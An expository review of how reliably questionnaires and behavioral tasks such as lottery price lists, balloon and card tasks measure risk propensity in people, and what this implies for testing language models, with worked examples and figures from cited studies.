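# The reliability of behavioral tasks as measures of risk propensity in language models

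## Risk propensity, the tasks that measure it, and what makes a measure reliable

Risk propensity is the tendency of a decision-maker to accept or avoid uncertain outcomes, relative to the choice with the highest expected payoff. An option's expected payoff is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Psychologists and economists measure risk propensity in people with questionnaires, gambles and card games. Researchers now give the same instruments to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. It is unclear whether the resulting scores describe anything lasting about a model, especially since several of the tasks measure risk propensity poorly in people.

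Part of the trouble is that "risk" has more than one meaning. Economists usually mean the variance of monetary outcomes, while psychologists and clinicians often mean behavior that may do harm, as Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. Smoking, for example, is risky in the clinician's sense but isn't a gamble for money. So a lottery task and a questionnaire about skydiving can both be said to measure risk even if they have little else in common.

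A propensity also differs from a capability. More capability never hurts performance on a task, but too much or too little risk aversion can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, and both do worse on average than someone who takes the $30 gamble. Expected payoff isn't the only reasonable standard, since someone who needs $10 for the train home has good reason to take the sure money.

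A language model's risk propensity matters when the model gives advice, acts as an agent or stands in for people in research. Financial companies already question their clients about risk, partly because the law on selling financial products requires it. A model that advises those clients may have its own tendency to seek or avoid risk, which it could bring to every conversation. The concern is more direct with agents, since an agent that places trades or runs an untested script on a live server takes the risk itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, call risk-taking a consequential dimension of agentic decision-making. They also note that it is tempting to ask a model how it would act, because this takes far fewer resources than testing what it does. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent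 Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, add that some researchers use models in place of human participants, so an error about a model's attitude to risk would lead to wrong conclusions about people.

### Questionnaires, counts and tasks

Frey and colleagues tested 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin on 39 measures of risk-taking. Each measure was a self-report, a count of real risky acts, or a behavioral task.

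In a self-report measure, respondents rate their own attitude to risk. The best-known example in work on language models is the DOSPERT questionnaire, which Blais and Weber (2006) revised in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*. It lists 30 activities, six in each of five domains: ethical, financial, health and safety, social, and recreational. Investing 10% of one's annual income in a new business is a financial item, and disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue is a social one. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each activity, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely), so a domain score runs from 6 to 42. They can also rate how risky each activity seems to them, which helps to distinguish people who like risk from people who don't perceive it. Blais and Weber found that one person's scores varied across the domains about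 seven times as much as people varied from each other, which is a good reason to report the five domain scores separately instead of adding them into a total.

Some measures count real acts, such as cigarettes smoked per day, alcohol use, drug use and gambling. People usually report these counts themselves, but the reports are about specific behavior. A language model has no such habits, so the nearest counterpart would be a log of its actions in deployment.

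A behavioral task is a test whose score comes from choices among risky options. Defenders of these tasks hold that describing a preference has no consequences for the speaker, and that only choices with money at stake reveal what the preference is. Defenders of self-reports answer that people know a good deal about themselves.

### Lotteries, described and sampled

The simplest task is a choice between two lotteries. One option might give 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while the other gives 3 points for sure. The evaluator presents a series of such pairs, and the score is the percentage of riskier choices.

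In a decision from description, the respondent reads the payoffs and probabilities, whereas in a decision from experience, they have to discover them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two formats with 100 students in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Half read the problems, and the other half saw two unlabeled buttons. Each click on a button drew one outcome from that button's lottery, and these students could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to draw from for real money.

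In the problem above, 36% of those who read the problem chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. The gap reversed when the choice was between a 10% chance of 32 points and a sure 3, with 48% of readers and 20% of samplers taking the gamble. Small samples explain much of this. Students drew a median of 15 outcomes per problem, and 18 of the 25 who sampled the 32-point lottery never saw the prize. A percentage of risky choices is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the format and which option holds the rare outcome.

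### The Holt-Laury price list

A multiple price list presents lottery choices in order and scores respondents by the point at which they switch from one option to the other. The standard version comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). In each of ten rows, the respondent chooses between option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 1/10 in the first row to 10/10 in the last. The experimenter then picks one row at random and plays the chosen option for money.

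| Row | Chance of higher prize | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | $1.64 | $0.48 | $1.17 |
| 2 | 2/10 | $1.68 | $0.85 | $0.83 |
| 3 | 3/10 | $1.72 | $1.23 | $0.50 |
| 4 | 4/10 | $1.76 | $1.60 | $0.16 |
| 5 | 5/10 | $1.80 | $1.98 | −$0.18 |
| 6 | 6/10 | $1.84 | $2.35 | −$0.51 |
| 7 | 7/10 | $1.88 | $2.73 | −$0.85 |
| 8 | 8/10 | $1.92 | $3.10 | −$1.18 |
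| 9 | 9/10 | $1.96 | $3.48 | −$1.52 |
| 10 | 10/10 | $2.00 | $3.85 | −$1.85 |

If p is the chance of the higher prize, A pays 1.60 + 0.40p on average and B pays 0.10 + 3.75p. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.45, between rows 4 and 5. A risk-neutral chooser, who looks only at expected payoff, therefore picks A in the first four rows and B in the last six. Row 10 also checks comprehension, because B pays $3.85 for certain there and A pays only $2.00.

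Someone who keeps choosing A after row 4 accepts a lower expected payoff in exchange for a narrower spread of payoffs. Holt and Laury quantify this preference with the utility function u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), where x is money and r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion (ln(x) replaces this formula when r = 1). When r = 0, utility equals the amount of money. When r is above 0, each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, and the chooser is risk-averse.

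Take r = 0.5, which amounts to comparing square roots. In row 6, A is worth 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 ≈ 1.35, and B is worth 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 ≈ 1.30, so this chooser still takes A. In row 7 the values are 1.37 and 1.47, and the chooser moves to B after six safe choices. Working backwards from the number of safe choices gives a range for r:

| Safe choices (A) | Range of r | Holt and Laury's label | Share of people, low real stakes |
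|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | highly risk loving | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | very risk loving | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | risk loving | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | risk neutral | 26% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | slightly risk averse | 26% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | risk averse | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | very risk averse | 13% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | highly risk averse | 3% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | stay in bed | 1% |

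On the first list, 28 of 212 people went back from B to A at some point, and Holt and Laury still scored them by counting all their A choices. Multiplying the payoffs by 20 made people much more risk-averse when the money was real, but changed little when it was imaginary, as it always is for a language model.

### Balloons and cards

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), the respondent inflates a balloon on a screen. The protocol in PhenX Toolkit's *Laboratory Test of Risk Taking (Balloon Analogue Risk Task)* uses 30 balloons. Each pump adds five cents to a temporary account, and the respondent can stop and collect at any time. If the balloon pops first, the respondent loses that money. The score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not pop.

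A common program draws a number from 1 to 128 at each pump, without putting it back, and pops the balloon when it draws the 1. The chance of popping is then 1/128 on the first pump and 1/127 on the second, as *Harshness and unpredictability during childhood* sets out. A balloon survives k pumps with probability (128 − k)/128, so at 5 cents a pump, a plan of k pumps earns 5k(128 − k)/128 cents on average. The average is highest at 64 pumps, which earn $1.60. Younger adults typically pump about half that many times, according to *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults*. A plan of 32 pumps earns $1.20 on average, a quarter less than the maximum.

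Stopping early may not be a sign of caution. The odds of popping are hidden, so a respondent may stop because they dislike risk or because they misjudge those odds. The score also leaves out popped balloons, which are disproportionately the ones the respondent meant to pump many times.

The Columbia Card Task (CCT) shows respondents the odds. *Jokers in the deck* (Kapadia, Tang and John, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which 32 cards lie face down and the respondent is told how many are loss cards, how many points a gain card adds and how many a loss card subtracts. Turning over a loss card also ends the round. The score is the number of cards the respondent turns over. In a common short form, the gain is 10 or 30 points, the loss is 250 or 750, and there are 1 or 3 loss cards. Respondents go through the eight possible combinations three times, for a total of 24 rounds.

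In a round with a gain of 30 per card, a loss of 750 and one loss card, turning another card has a positive expected payoff if 30(n − 1) exceeds 750, where n is the number of cards left. This holds while more than 26 cards remain, so a risk-neutral player turns six of the 32 cards and is indifferent about the seventh. In an example from *A Censored Mixture Model for Modeling Risk Taking*, a player in this round finds ten gain cards and then the loss card, for a total of 10 × 30 − 750 = −450. If the loss is 250 instead, the risk-neutral player turns 23 cards; with a gain of 10 and a loss of 750, the risk-neutral player turns none. A respondent who turns eight cards every time therefore takes too much risk in some rounds and too little in others, relative to a risk-neutral player, and an average over rounds hides this difference.

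The task comes in several versions. In the Cold version, the respondent chooses how many cards to turn over at the start of the round and typically sees no results until the end of the game. In the Hot version, the respondent turns over one card at a time and sees each result. An early loss card ends the round before the respondent has shown how far they would have gone. Some researchers avoid this by secretly placing the loss cards last, which deceives respondents and teaches them that loss cards are rare. In the Warm version, the respondent picks all the cards first and then watches them turn over.

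### True values and error

The basic model of measurement splits a score in two:

score = true value + error

The true value is the average a respondent would reach over endless repetitions of the test, and error is whatever pushes a single result away from it. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the variance of scores across respondents is the sum of the two variances, and

reliability = variance of true values / total variance

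Suppose the true numbers of safe choices on a price list have a variance of 2 across respondents, and error adds a variance of 1. The reliability is then 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. If respondents complete the same list twice, with independent errors each time, the two sets of scores share only the true values, so they also correlate at 2/3.

That correlation is the test-retest reliability. Frey and colleagues estimated it by having 109 of their participants repeat the whole battery, including the price list, after six months. A high value means that the people who were cautious in the first session were mostly the cautious ones in the second.

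Internal consistency is the degree to which the items of a test correlate with one another. Measuring it takes only one session, and the usual index is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of c between them, the standardized form of alpha is kc/(1 + (k − 1)c), so six items that correlate at 0.4 on average give 0.8. The five domains of the English DOSPERT had alphas between 0.71 and 0.86.

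Neither figure shows what the test measures. In the equation, "true" only means repeatable, and a respondent who always picks option B, whatever it is, has a perfectly repeatable score. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about alpha, noting that a habit of answering in one direction can make items correlate just as a shared attitude would.

Validity is whether the score measures risk propensity at all. Convergent validity is agreement between tests meant to measure the same thing. If the balloon task and the card task both measure risk propensity, people who pump the most should also tend to turn the most cards. Error limits the observed agreement, since under this model the correlation between two tests cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two tests that each have a reliability of 0.5 can correlate at no more than 0.5, even if their true values correlate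 perfectly.

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts behavior outside the test. When Lejuez, Read and colleagues (2002) introduced the balloon task in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking*, they found that scores correlated with self-reported addictive, health and safety risk behaviors. The scores also explained some variance that demographics and questionnaires did not explain. Self-reports are weaker evidence than records of the behavior would have been.

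### Who is the respondent?

Because reliability is the ratio of true variance to total variance, it depends on who takes the test. If the error variance stays at 1 but the respondents are more alike, so that the variance of their true values is 0.25 instead of 2, the reliability of the same test falls from 0.67 to 0.2. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* accordingly defines reliability as consistency over repetitions of a procedure in a population. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) cites Lee Cronbach, of Cronbach's alpha, as saying that psychometric theorists gave little attention to samples and populations before 1951.

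Researchers testing language models have to decide what counts as one respondent, a choice that doesn't arise in studies of people. Meyer and colleagues treat each model as one respondent and compare 56 models, 46 open-source and 10 proprietary. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead treat each prompt to a model with a fresh memory as an independent observation. They ran 100 simulations of each model under each condition.

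The convention of Wang and colleagues suits their purpose, which is to compare average behavior between conditions, but it gives no basis for a reliability coefficient. Runs of one model under one prompt differ only by chance, and no run has a lasting trait that a second test could measure again. The variance of true values between runs is therefore zero, and so is the reliability, even if 100 runs estimate the model's average precisely. Giving each run a persona, such as an occupation, creates differences that last as long as the persona does, but they come from the prompt. Wang and colleagues advise against personas unless the research calls for them.

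Treating models as respondents makes the coefficient meaningful, but its value then depends on which models are tested. The open-source models that Meyer and colleagues studied range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models that varied may show large, lasting differences, and therefore high reliability, on a test that cannot be used to distinguish the three or four strong models a bank is considering. The bank needs to know the reliability among models like those. A team that has already chosen one model needs the size of the measurement error instead of the coefficient, expressed as a number of safe choices, pumps or cards.

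## What studies of people found about risk tasks

In people, a score on one risk task poorly predicts scores on other tasks or answers on a questionnaire, and only moderately predicts the score on the same task six months later. Economists call the inconsistency between tasks the risk elicitation puzzle, a name from a 2017 paper by Pedroni and colleagues. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, cite that paper and five others that found measured risk preferences to be unstable across methods or over time. An evaluator who gives the same tasks to a language model needs to know why the tasks give different results in people, because some possible causes depend on human moods and memories while others come from the tasks themselves.

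### The Basel-Berlin study

Frey and colleagues tested 1,507 healthy young adults for about eight hours each. This produced 39 scores per person: 22 from questionnaires, nine from behavioral tasks, and eight from counts of risky acts. The tasks included the balloon task, the card task, a price list, and lotteries that participants either read about or sampled. Most tasks involved real money. Participants started with a bonus of 10 euros in Berlin or 15 francs in Basel, and the outcome of one randomly chosen task could double it or reduce it to zero.

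After adjusting for age, sex and city, Frey and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.08 between tasks and 0.20 between self-reports. The mean correlation between tasks and self-reports was 0.06, so a typical pair shared less than half a percent of its variance (0.06 squared is 0.0036). Tasks had a mean correlation of 0.03 with the risky acts that people reported, compared with 0.13 for self-reports.

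A correlation only picks up straight-line relationships, so the team also ranked everyone from most to least risk-taking on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. Some people would average near the top and others near the bottom if the measures agreed, while nearly everyone would average near the middle if they disagreed completely. The average ranks from the tasks looked almost the same as averages of random ranks.

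The team then fitted a model that divides the variance of each measure into a part shared by all measures, which they call R, a general factor of risk preference, parts shared by a few, and a remainder. R accounted for much of the variance in several self-reports and counts, but for little or none in the tasks. Only one of the model's seven narrower factors linked tasks to each other, and it covered choices between lotteries. When the team kept only the measures with strong links to others, 13 of the 39 remained, and none was a task.

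In the six-month retest of 109 Berlin participants, the mean correlation was 0.46 for tasks, 0.68 for self-reports and 0.65 for counts. The correlation for R was 0.85. The figure for tasks is imprecise because the sample was small, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.63.

### Evidence from long-running surveys

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 33 panels, which are surveys that question the same people repeatedly over the years. The panels covered 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. A retest correlation in such data can be low because the answers are noisy or because people have changed, and the team separated the two with this model:

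retest correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − c × (1 − s^t))

Here c is the share of the reliable variance that is open to change, and s is how stable that share is from one year to the next. At t = 0 the right-hand side equals the reliability, so the reliability is the correlation a retest would give if people had no time to change. It was 0.25 for tasks (95% interval 0.17 to 0.34), 0.61 for self-reports and 0.60 for counts. Tasks were less repeatable than the measures of any other trait in the comparison, including self-reports of mood and emotion, which people expect to vary.

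| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task with another task | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-report with another self-report | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Task with self-report | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Task with count of risky acts | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Self-report with count of risky acts | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Repeatability of tasks | 0.46 (six months) | 0.25 (estimated reliability) |
| Repeatability of self-reports | 0.68 (six months) | 0.61 (estimated reliability) |

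Bagaïni and colleagues describe the correlations between categories as about 0.1 or less, although their own estimate of the correlation between tasks and self-reports is 0.15. Their tasks correlated with each other more strongly than those Frey and colleagues used in Basel and Berlin, perhaps because nearly all of their tasks concerned money, whereas Frey and colleagues also used balloons, cards and a traffic test. The lower repeatability may be due to the setting, since Frey and colleagues tested people in private cubicles with a lab manager on hand, which isn't possible in a large survey.

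### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Charles Spearman worked out how to allow for the limit that noise puts on the agreement between two tests, and Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give his correction for attenuation:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Correcting for noise with the average reliabilities from Basel and Berlin raises the correlation between tasks and self-reports from 0.06 to 0.06 / √(0.46 × 0.68) ≈ 0.11. If noise were the only problem, the true correlation would be 1 and the observed one about 0.56, roughly nine times what Frey and colleagues found. The same correction raises the correlation between tasks from 0.08 to about 0.17. Frey and colleagues also corrected each pair of measures separately, and the gap between tasks and self-reports remained.

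Noise could explain more of the low correlations in the panel data. The correction gives 0.15 / √(0.25 × 0.61) ≈ 0.38 between tasks and self-reports, and 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 between tasks. The second result would mean that the tasks measure nearly the same thing and correlate weakly only because they are so noisy. However, it depends heavily on the exact reliability. If the reliability is 0.34, the top of the interval, the corrected correlation is 0.59, and if it is 0.17, the bottom, the result is 1.18, which is impossible. This is why Frey and colleagues cite advice to correct only measures with a reliability of at least 0.7. The formula also assumes that errors in the two tests are unrelated, but people in the panels took both in the same survey wave, so a bad day could have affected both.

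Bagaïni and colleagues also tested the noise explanation by examining what predicted how well a pair of measures agreed. Pairs agreed better when both measures concerned the same area of life, which explained 11.2% of the variance in agreement, or were of the same kind, which explained 7.5%. Reliability explained less than 1%. This is evidence that noise isn't the main reason some pairs agree better than others, though it could still lower all the correlations. The results for self-reports and counts are clearer evidence against the noise explanation. Both have a reliability of about 0.6, so they could correlate at up to about 0.6 despite the noise, but their average correlation was 0.06.

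The best evidence on tasks and self-reports comes from *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025), which measured the noise directly. The study combined eight datasets with about 13,000 participants, who rated their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. They also made paid choices that showed what guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery. Most of the datasets included two versions of the paid choices, so the team could use each version to correct for noise in the other. They studied risk and five other preferences, such as impatience and altruism, and even after the correction no self-rating correlated with its paid counterpart at more than about 0.35. Self-rated risk tolerance was more closely related to how much money people gave away in a paid altruism game than to their paid choices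 about risk.

Measurement error explains some of the disagreement between risk tasks and self-reports, but most of the disagreement remains after correcting for it. It is less clear whether measurement error also explains the disagreement among tasks. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, measured the risk attitudes of 819 students with four methods and found that the correlations between the methods rose substantially after correcting for measurement error.

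### Tasks that move everyone alike

A task can have low reliability without being especially noisy, because reliability also falls when respondents are alike. Experimenters favor tasks that affect everyone in the same way, and those tasks are the least useful for telling people apart. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox.

In one study, students completed seven classic tasks of attention and self-control twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, participants report which way an arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. People are reliably slower when the arrows conflict, and the usual score is the difference between the two reaction times. In the first group of students, that difference had a typical error of 15 milliseconds, smaller than the 24 and 32 milliseconds for the reaction times themselves. Yet its reliability was only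 0.40, compared with 0.74 and 0.66 for the raw times. The subtraction removed most of the differences between fast and slow people, which were largely what made the raw times repeatable. In another task, students recognized a large letter faster than the small letters that compose it. This effect was strong in every session, but its estimated reliability was zero. An impulsivity questionnaire designed to distinguish people had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91 with the same students.

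None of the seven tasks measured risk-taking. The closest evidence from economics is *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022), which studied whether people's choices are consistent with any fixed ranking of the options. Across eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants, including some datasets on choices under risk, the reliability of these consistency scores was moderate to poor. Nitsch and colleagues attributed this more to small differences between people than to large errors, and the results of letting participants revise their earlier choices supported that explanation. But consistency is different from risk propensity, and people may well differ more in risk propensity.

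Small errors can also change how the price list ranks people, because most people make a similar number of safe choices. In Holt and Laury's experiment with low stakes, three quarters of people made four, five or six safe choices out of ten, and the standard deviation was about 1.4 choices. If a list with that spread has a reliability of 0.46, the average for tasks in Basel and Berlin, its typical error is about one choice, which is enough to change the order of many people.

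Bagaïni and colleagues suggest a related cause, which is that laboratory tasks are "strong" situations, so tightly structured that personal tendencies have little effect on what people choose. The last row of the price list is an extreme case, because both payments are certain and the choice doesn't depend on the person's attitude to risk. Everyday decisions, such as whether to leave a steady job, come with fewer instructions, so temperament can influence them more.

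*Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) argues that low reliability weakens comparisons between groups as well as between individuals, although it is sometimes said to be harmless for groups. Noise widens the spread of scores within each group, which makes the difference between the groups smaller relative to that spread. In the basic model, where each score is a true value plus error, the standardized difference is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.25 cuts it in half. The same loss would affect a comparison between two families of language models if the evaluator had only one noisy score for each model.

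### Strategies, arithmetic and too few trials

Tasks may also give conflicting results because they require different skills. The balloon task rewards people who learn quickly, and the card task rewards those who can weigh three numbers at once. Frey and colleagues suggest that people often have no ready-made preference in such a task and form one on the spot from the wording, the layout and whatever comes to mind. Hertwig and colleagues found that students who read about a lottery chose differently from students who sampled it, which shows how much the format can matter. On this view, tasks are useful for studying how people respond to a particular format but are poor measures of a general trait.

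Some people misunderstand the task. Caferra and colleagues gave 97 economics students a price list and a simple task with a single choice between gambles. A quarter of the students completed only one of the two correctly. The students made a first decision, practiced for 24 rounds with real dice and wrote down the results, then made a final decision. Those who made mistakes in these records during the price list tended to become more cautious in their final choices, but this didn't happen with the simple task. A high number of safe choices on a price list may therefore partly reflect confusion. In Basel and Berlin, however, skill with numbers was only weakly related to the factor that the lottery tasks shared, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

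Stakes of a few euros might also be too small for people to take seriously. Frey and colleagues consider this possible, but point out that self-reports agree with each other even without payment.

A simpler problem is that a task may have too few trials. When people rate their own willingness to take risks, they can draw on years of experience, whereas a task records only a handful of decisions. Adding trials should make a task more reliable. The formula for Cronbach's alpha shows that if a task has a reliability of 0.25, the average of five equally good versions with independent errors would reach about 0.63, slightly above the estimate for self-reports. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tested more than 250 people over several days and found that reliability improved with the number of trials, although some tests might need more than one session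 to measure a stable trait. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than single questions.

Combining measures improves reliability only if their errors are independent. Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one factor, but its retest correlation was barely higher than those of the separate tasks. They suspect that lotteries partly share a passing state, such as a person's mood or approach that day. If so, adding more lotteries to the same session would measure that state more precisely without making the score more stable over time.

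### The case for tasks and the case against self-reports

Unlike studies that found tasks unreliable, *Measuring time and risk preferences* reported high reliability for the two choice tasks it tested, with individual characteristics "remarkably stable over time". The results also correlated well with the financial decisions people reported, but hardly at all with their decisions in other areas of life that involve risk. This fits a narrower interpretation of the tasks, in which a lottery measures someone's attitude to gambles over money and is unlikely to predict smoking or rock climbing.

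In the datasets that Chapman and colleagues used, two versions of the paid risk task in the same survey correlated at 0.65 to 0.75, far higher than the 0.25 from the panels. Time probably explains part of the difference, because a person who completes both versions in one sitting is in the same mood and reads the instructions the same way. An evaluator who reports only agreement within a session would make a task look more reliable than it is.

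Redesigning a task can also make it more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* changed the flanker task and similar tests so that participants had to process the conflicting information, and reliably measured differences between people in under 100 trials per task. Those tests measure cognitive control, and a similar redesign of a risk task would have to use choices on which people really differ.

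Self-reports may agree with each other for reasons unrelated to risk. They share a format, and participants in Basel and Berlin answered them one after another, which could have inflated the correlations. Frey and colleagues reply that participants also did the tasks in a block and the results still didn't agree, and that order within a day can't explain why answers stay similar after six months. But a lasting habit of using rating scales in a certain way could explain both the agreement between self-reports and their stability. Chapman and colleagues found that many people chose 0, 5 or 10 on an 11-point scale, especially people who did worse on tests of cognitive ability.

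The strongest reason to think that self-reports reflect more than answering habits, such as ticking the middle of a scale, is that other people's reports support them. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity, a related trait, in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports from people who knew the respondent, while tasks correlated with those reports at only about 0.1. The respondent's answering habits can't produce a friend's description. For risk-taking in people, then, the evidence favors self-reports over tasks, but by less than the agreement among self-reports would suggest.

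### Which causes could operate in a language model

Several causes of low reliability in people don't apply to language models. A model with fixed parameters doesn't get bored during a long task or change through experience between two tests, and if each test starts a new conversation, it can't remember its earlier answers. Small stakes aren't a cause either, since the model never receives the money. A drop in its retest correlation must come from something else, such as randomness in how it generates text, a change in the prompt or an update by its developer.

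The main defense of self-reports is that people can answer a question about risk by recalling what they have done, and their friends can check the answer. This defense doesn't apply to language models, because a model that says it would probably try bungee jumping has no such history to recall.

The reliability paradox could be worse in models than in people. If several models all calculated the expected payoffs on the price list correctly and followed them, each would make the same four safe choices every time. Their scores would be perfectly repeatable, but with no variance in the scores, a reliability coefficient would be undefined. Weaker models might give different answers only because they get the arithmetic wrong, in which case the task would rank them by ability. Models may also respond to the wording and layout of each task, as people do, and then a balloon task and a lottery could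 give conflicting results for the same reasons as in the Basel-Berlin Risk Study.

Habits of answering, such as picking option B, also carry over to language models, and Meyer and colleagues looked for them when they gave the Basel-Berlin battery to 56 models. Having too few trials is the easiest problem to fix, because an evaluator can run the same task thousands of times at little cost. But repetition only averages out random error, so it would not remove these habits.

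## Choosing a task and a response format for a language model

An evaluator has to choose a task and a response format, and decide whether the model may reason before answering and how realistic the setting should be. Any of these choices can change how cautious a model looks. The best choice depends mainly on how people will use the model, but some options also make it easier to rule out other explanations of a score.

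### Described lotteries, past outcomes and games

Described lotteries are inexpensive to run and let the evaluator set every payoff and probability, but they make expected payoffs easy to calculate. An evaluator can instead show the model a list of past outcomes, such as 15 payments of $100 and five of $0, and let it infer the odds.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared gambles presented as descriptions with gambles presented as past outcomes, using 20 models and 360 people. It used three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. The choices of three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who always takes the higher expected payoff. For leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, the correlation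 was below 0.5. Switching from descriptions to past outcomes had a large effect on the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models, but a moderate effect on the three leading reasoning models. The evidence is narrow because it comes from only three pairs of gambles, all chosen from cases where people tend to depart from expected payoffs.

Sequential games are closer to the work of an agent, which acts, sees the result and acts again. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models with people in the same task environments and found that the models occupied a narrow part of the human range, and such a narrow spread lowers reliability.

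Games also mix risk propensity with skill and learning. One remedy is to vary the risk within a game and see how each model responds. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in poker by raising the cost of entering a hand. Most models then played fewer hands. Some cut back on everything, while others kept playing but raised less often. A simple count of hands played doesn't separate risk propensity from skill, but comparing each model's play at different entry costs removes some of the effect of skill.

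### One answer or many turns

In the card and balloon tasks, a model can either state in one answer how many cards to turn over or how many times to pump, as in the Cold version of the card task, or decide step by step, as in the Hot version. A single answer takes less computation, and an early loss can't cut the round short. However, anything that makes the model favor large numbers will then look like risk-taking.

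Kocielnik and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they used the one-answer format for both tasks. They built vectors from instructions to take or avoid risk, and adding these vectors to the internal activations of four models changed the models' choices. When they removed the parts of the vectors that matched surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect remained (95% interval 18% to 47%). An evaluator can check for this by also asking how many cards to leave face down, so that the cautious answer is the larger number.

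Playing turn by turn lets the model react to results, but its earlier answers stay in the conversation and may influence later ones. This can also happen with a series of lotteries. Wang, Yao and colleagues gave four models 25 problems in which they divided 100 points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The score measured how consistent the choices were with maximizing some utility function, with 1 meaning fully consistent. Putting all 25 problems in one prompt instead of separate turns lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.95 to 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at about 1.

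Wang, Yao and colleagues recommend asking each question in a separate turn and keeping the earlier dialogue, because people take such tests in sequence. A new conversation for each question is safer for estimating reliability, since the usual formulas assume independent errors.

### Free text, forced choice and token probabilities

A free-text answer lets the model name any number, but the evaluator has to extract it, and the model sometimes refuses to answer. A fixed list of options is easier to score but can change the result. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested four models on five decisions from economic games, one of them about risk. Replacing the open range with 21 options significantly changed the answers in 11 of 20 comparisons. They recommend using open-ended answers where possible and reporting the share that are invalid.

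With a forced choice between A and B, the evaluator can sometimes read the model's probabilities directly. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit. If u is the logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, then

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ)

A single reading of the logits shows how strongly the model favors A, without repeated sampling. However, companies often don't provide access to them for proprietary models.

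Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used logits for seven open models and mostly repeated sampling for five proprietary ones. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. The model had to answer at once with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's value to the model is

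V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a positive β means risk aversion. Suppose portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. B is worth 5 − 875β more than A, so a model prefers B if its β is below about 0.0057. All 12 models had a positive β. Qwen 3 (14B), at 0.003, should take B, while Ministral 3 (8B), at 0.011, should take A.

To check that the method can recover a known preference, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose as if β were 0.0045. Their estimate on new portfolios was 0.00456. Models without this training may not have had a stable preference to recover. In every model, adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two changed the relative odds between those two, which it should not do. Rewording the prompt also lowered Ministral's β from 0.011 to 0.004, a difference equal to most of the range between models.

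The token probabilities of the two labels can also leave out part of a model's answer. Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

### Choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one higher

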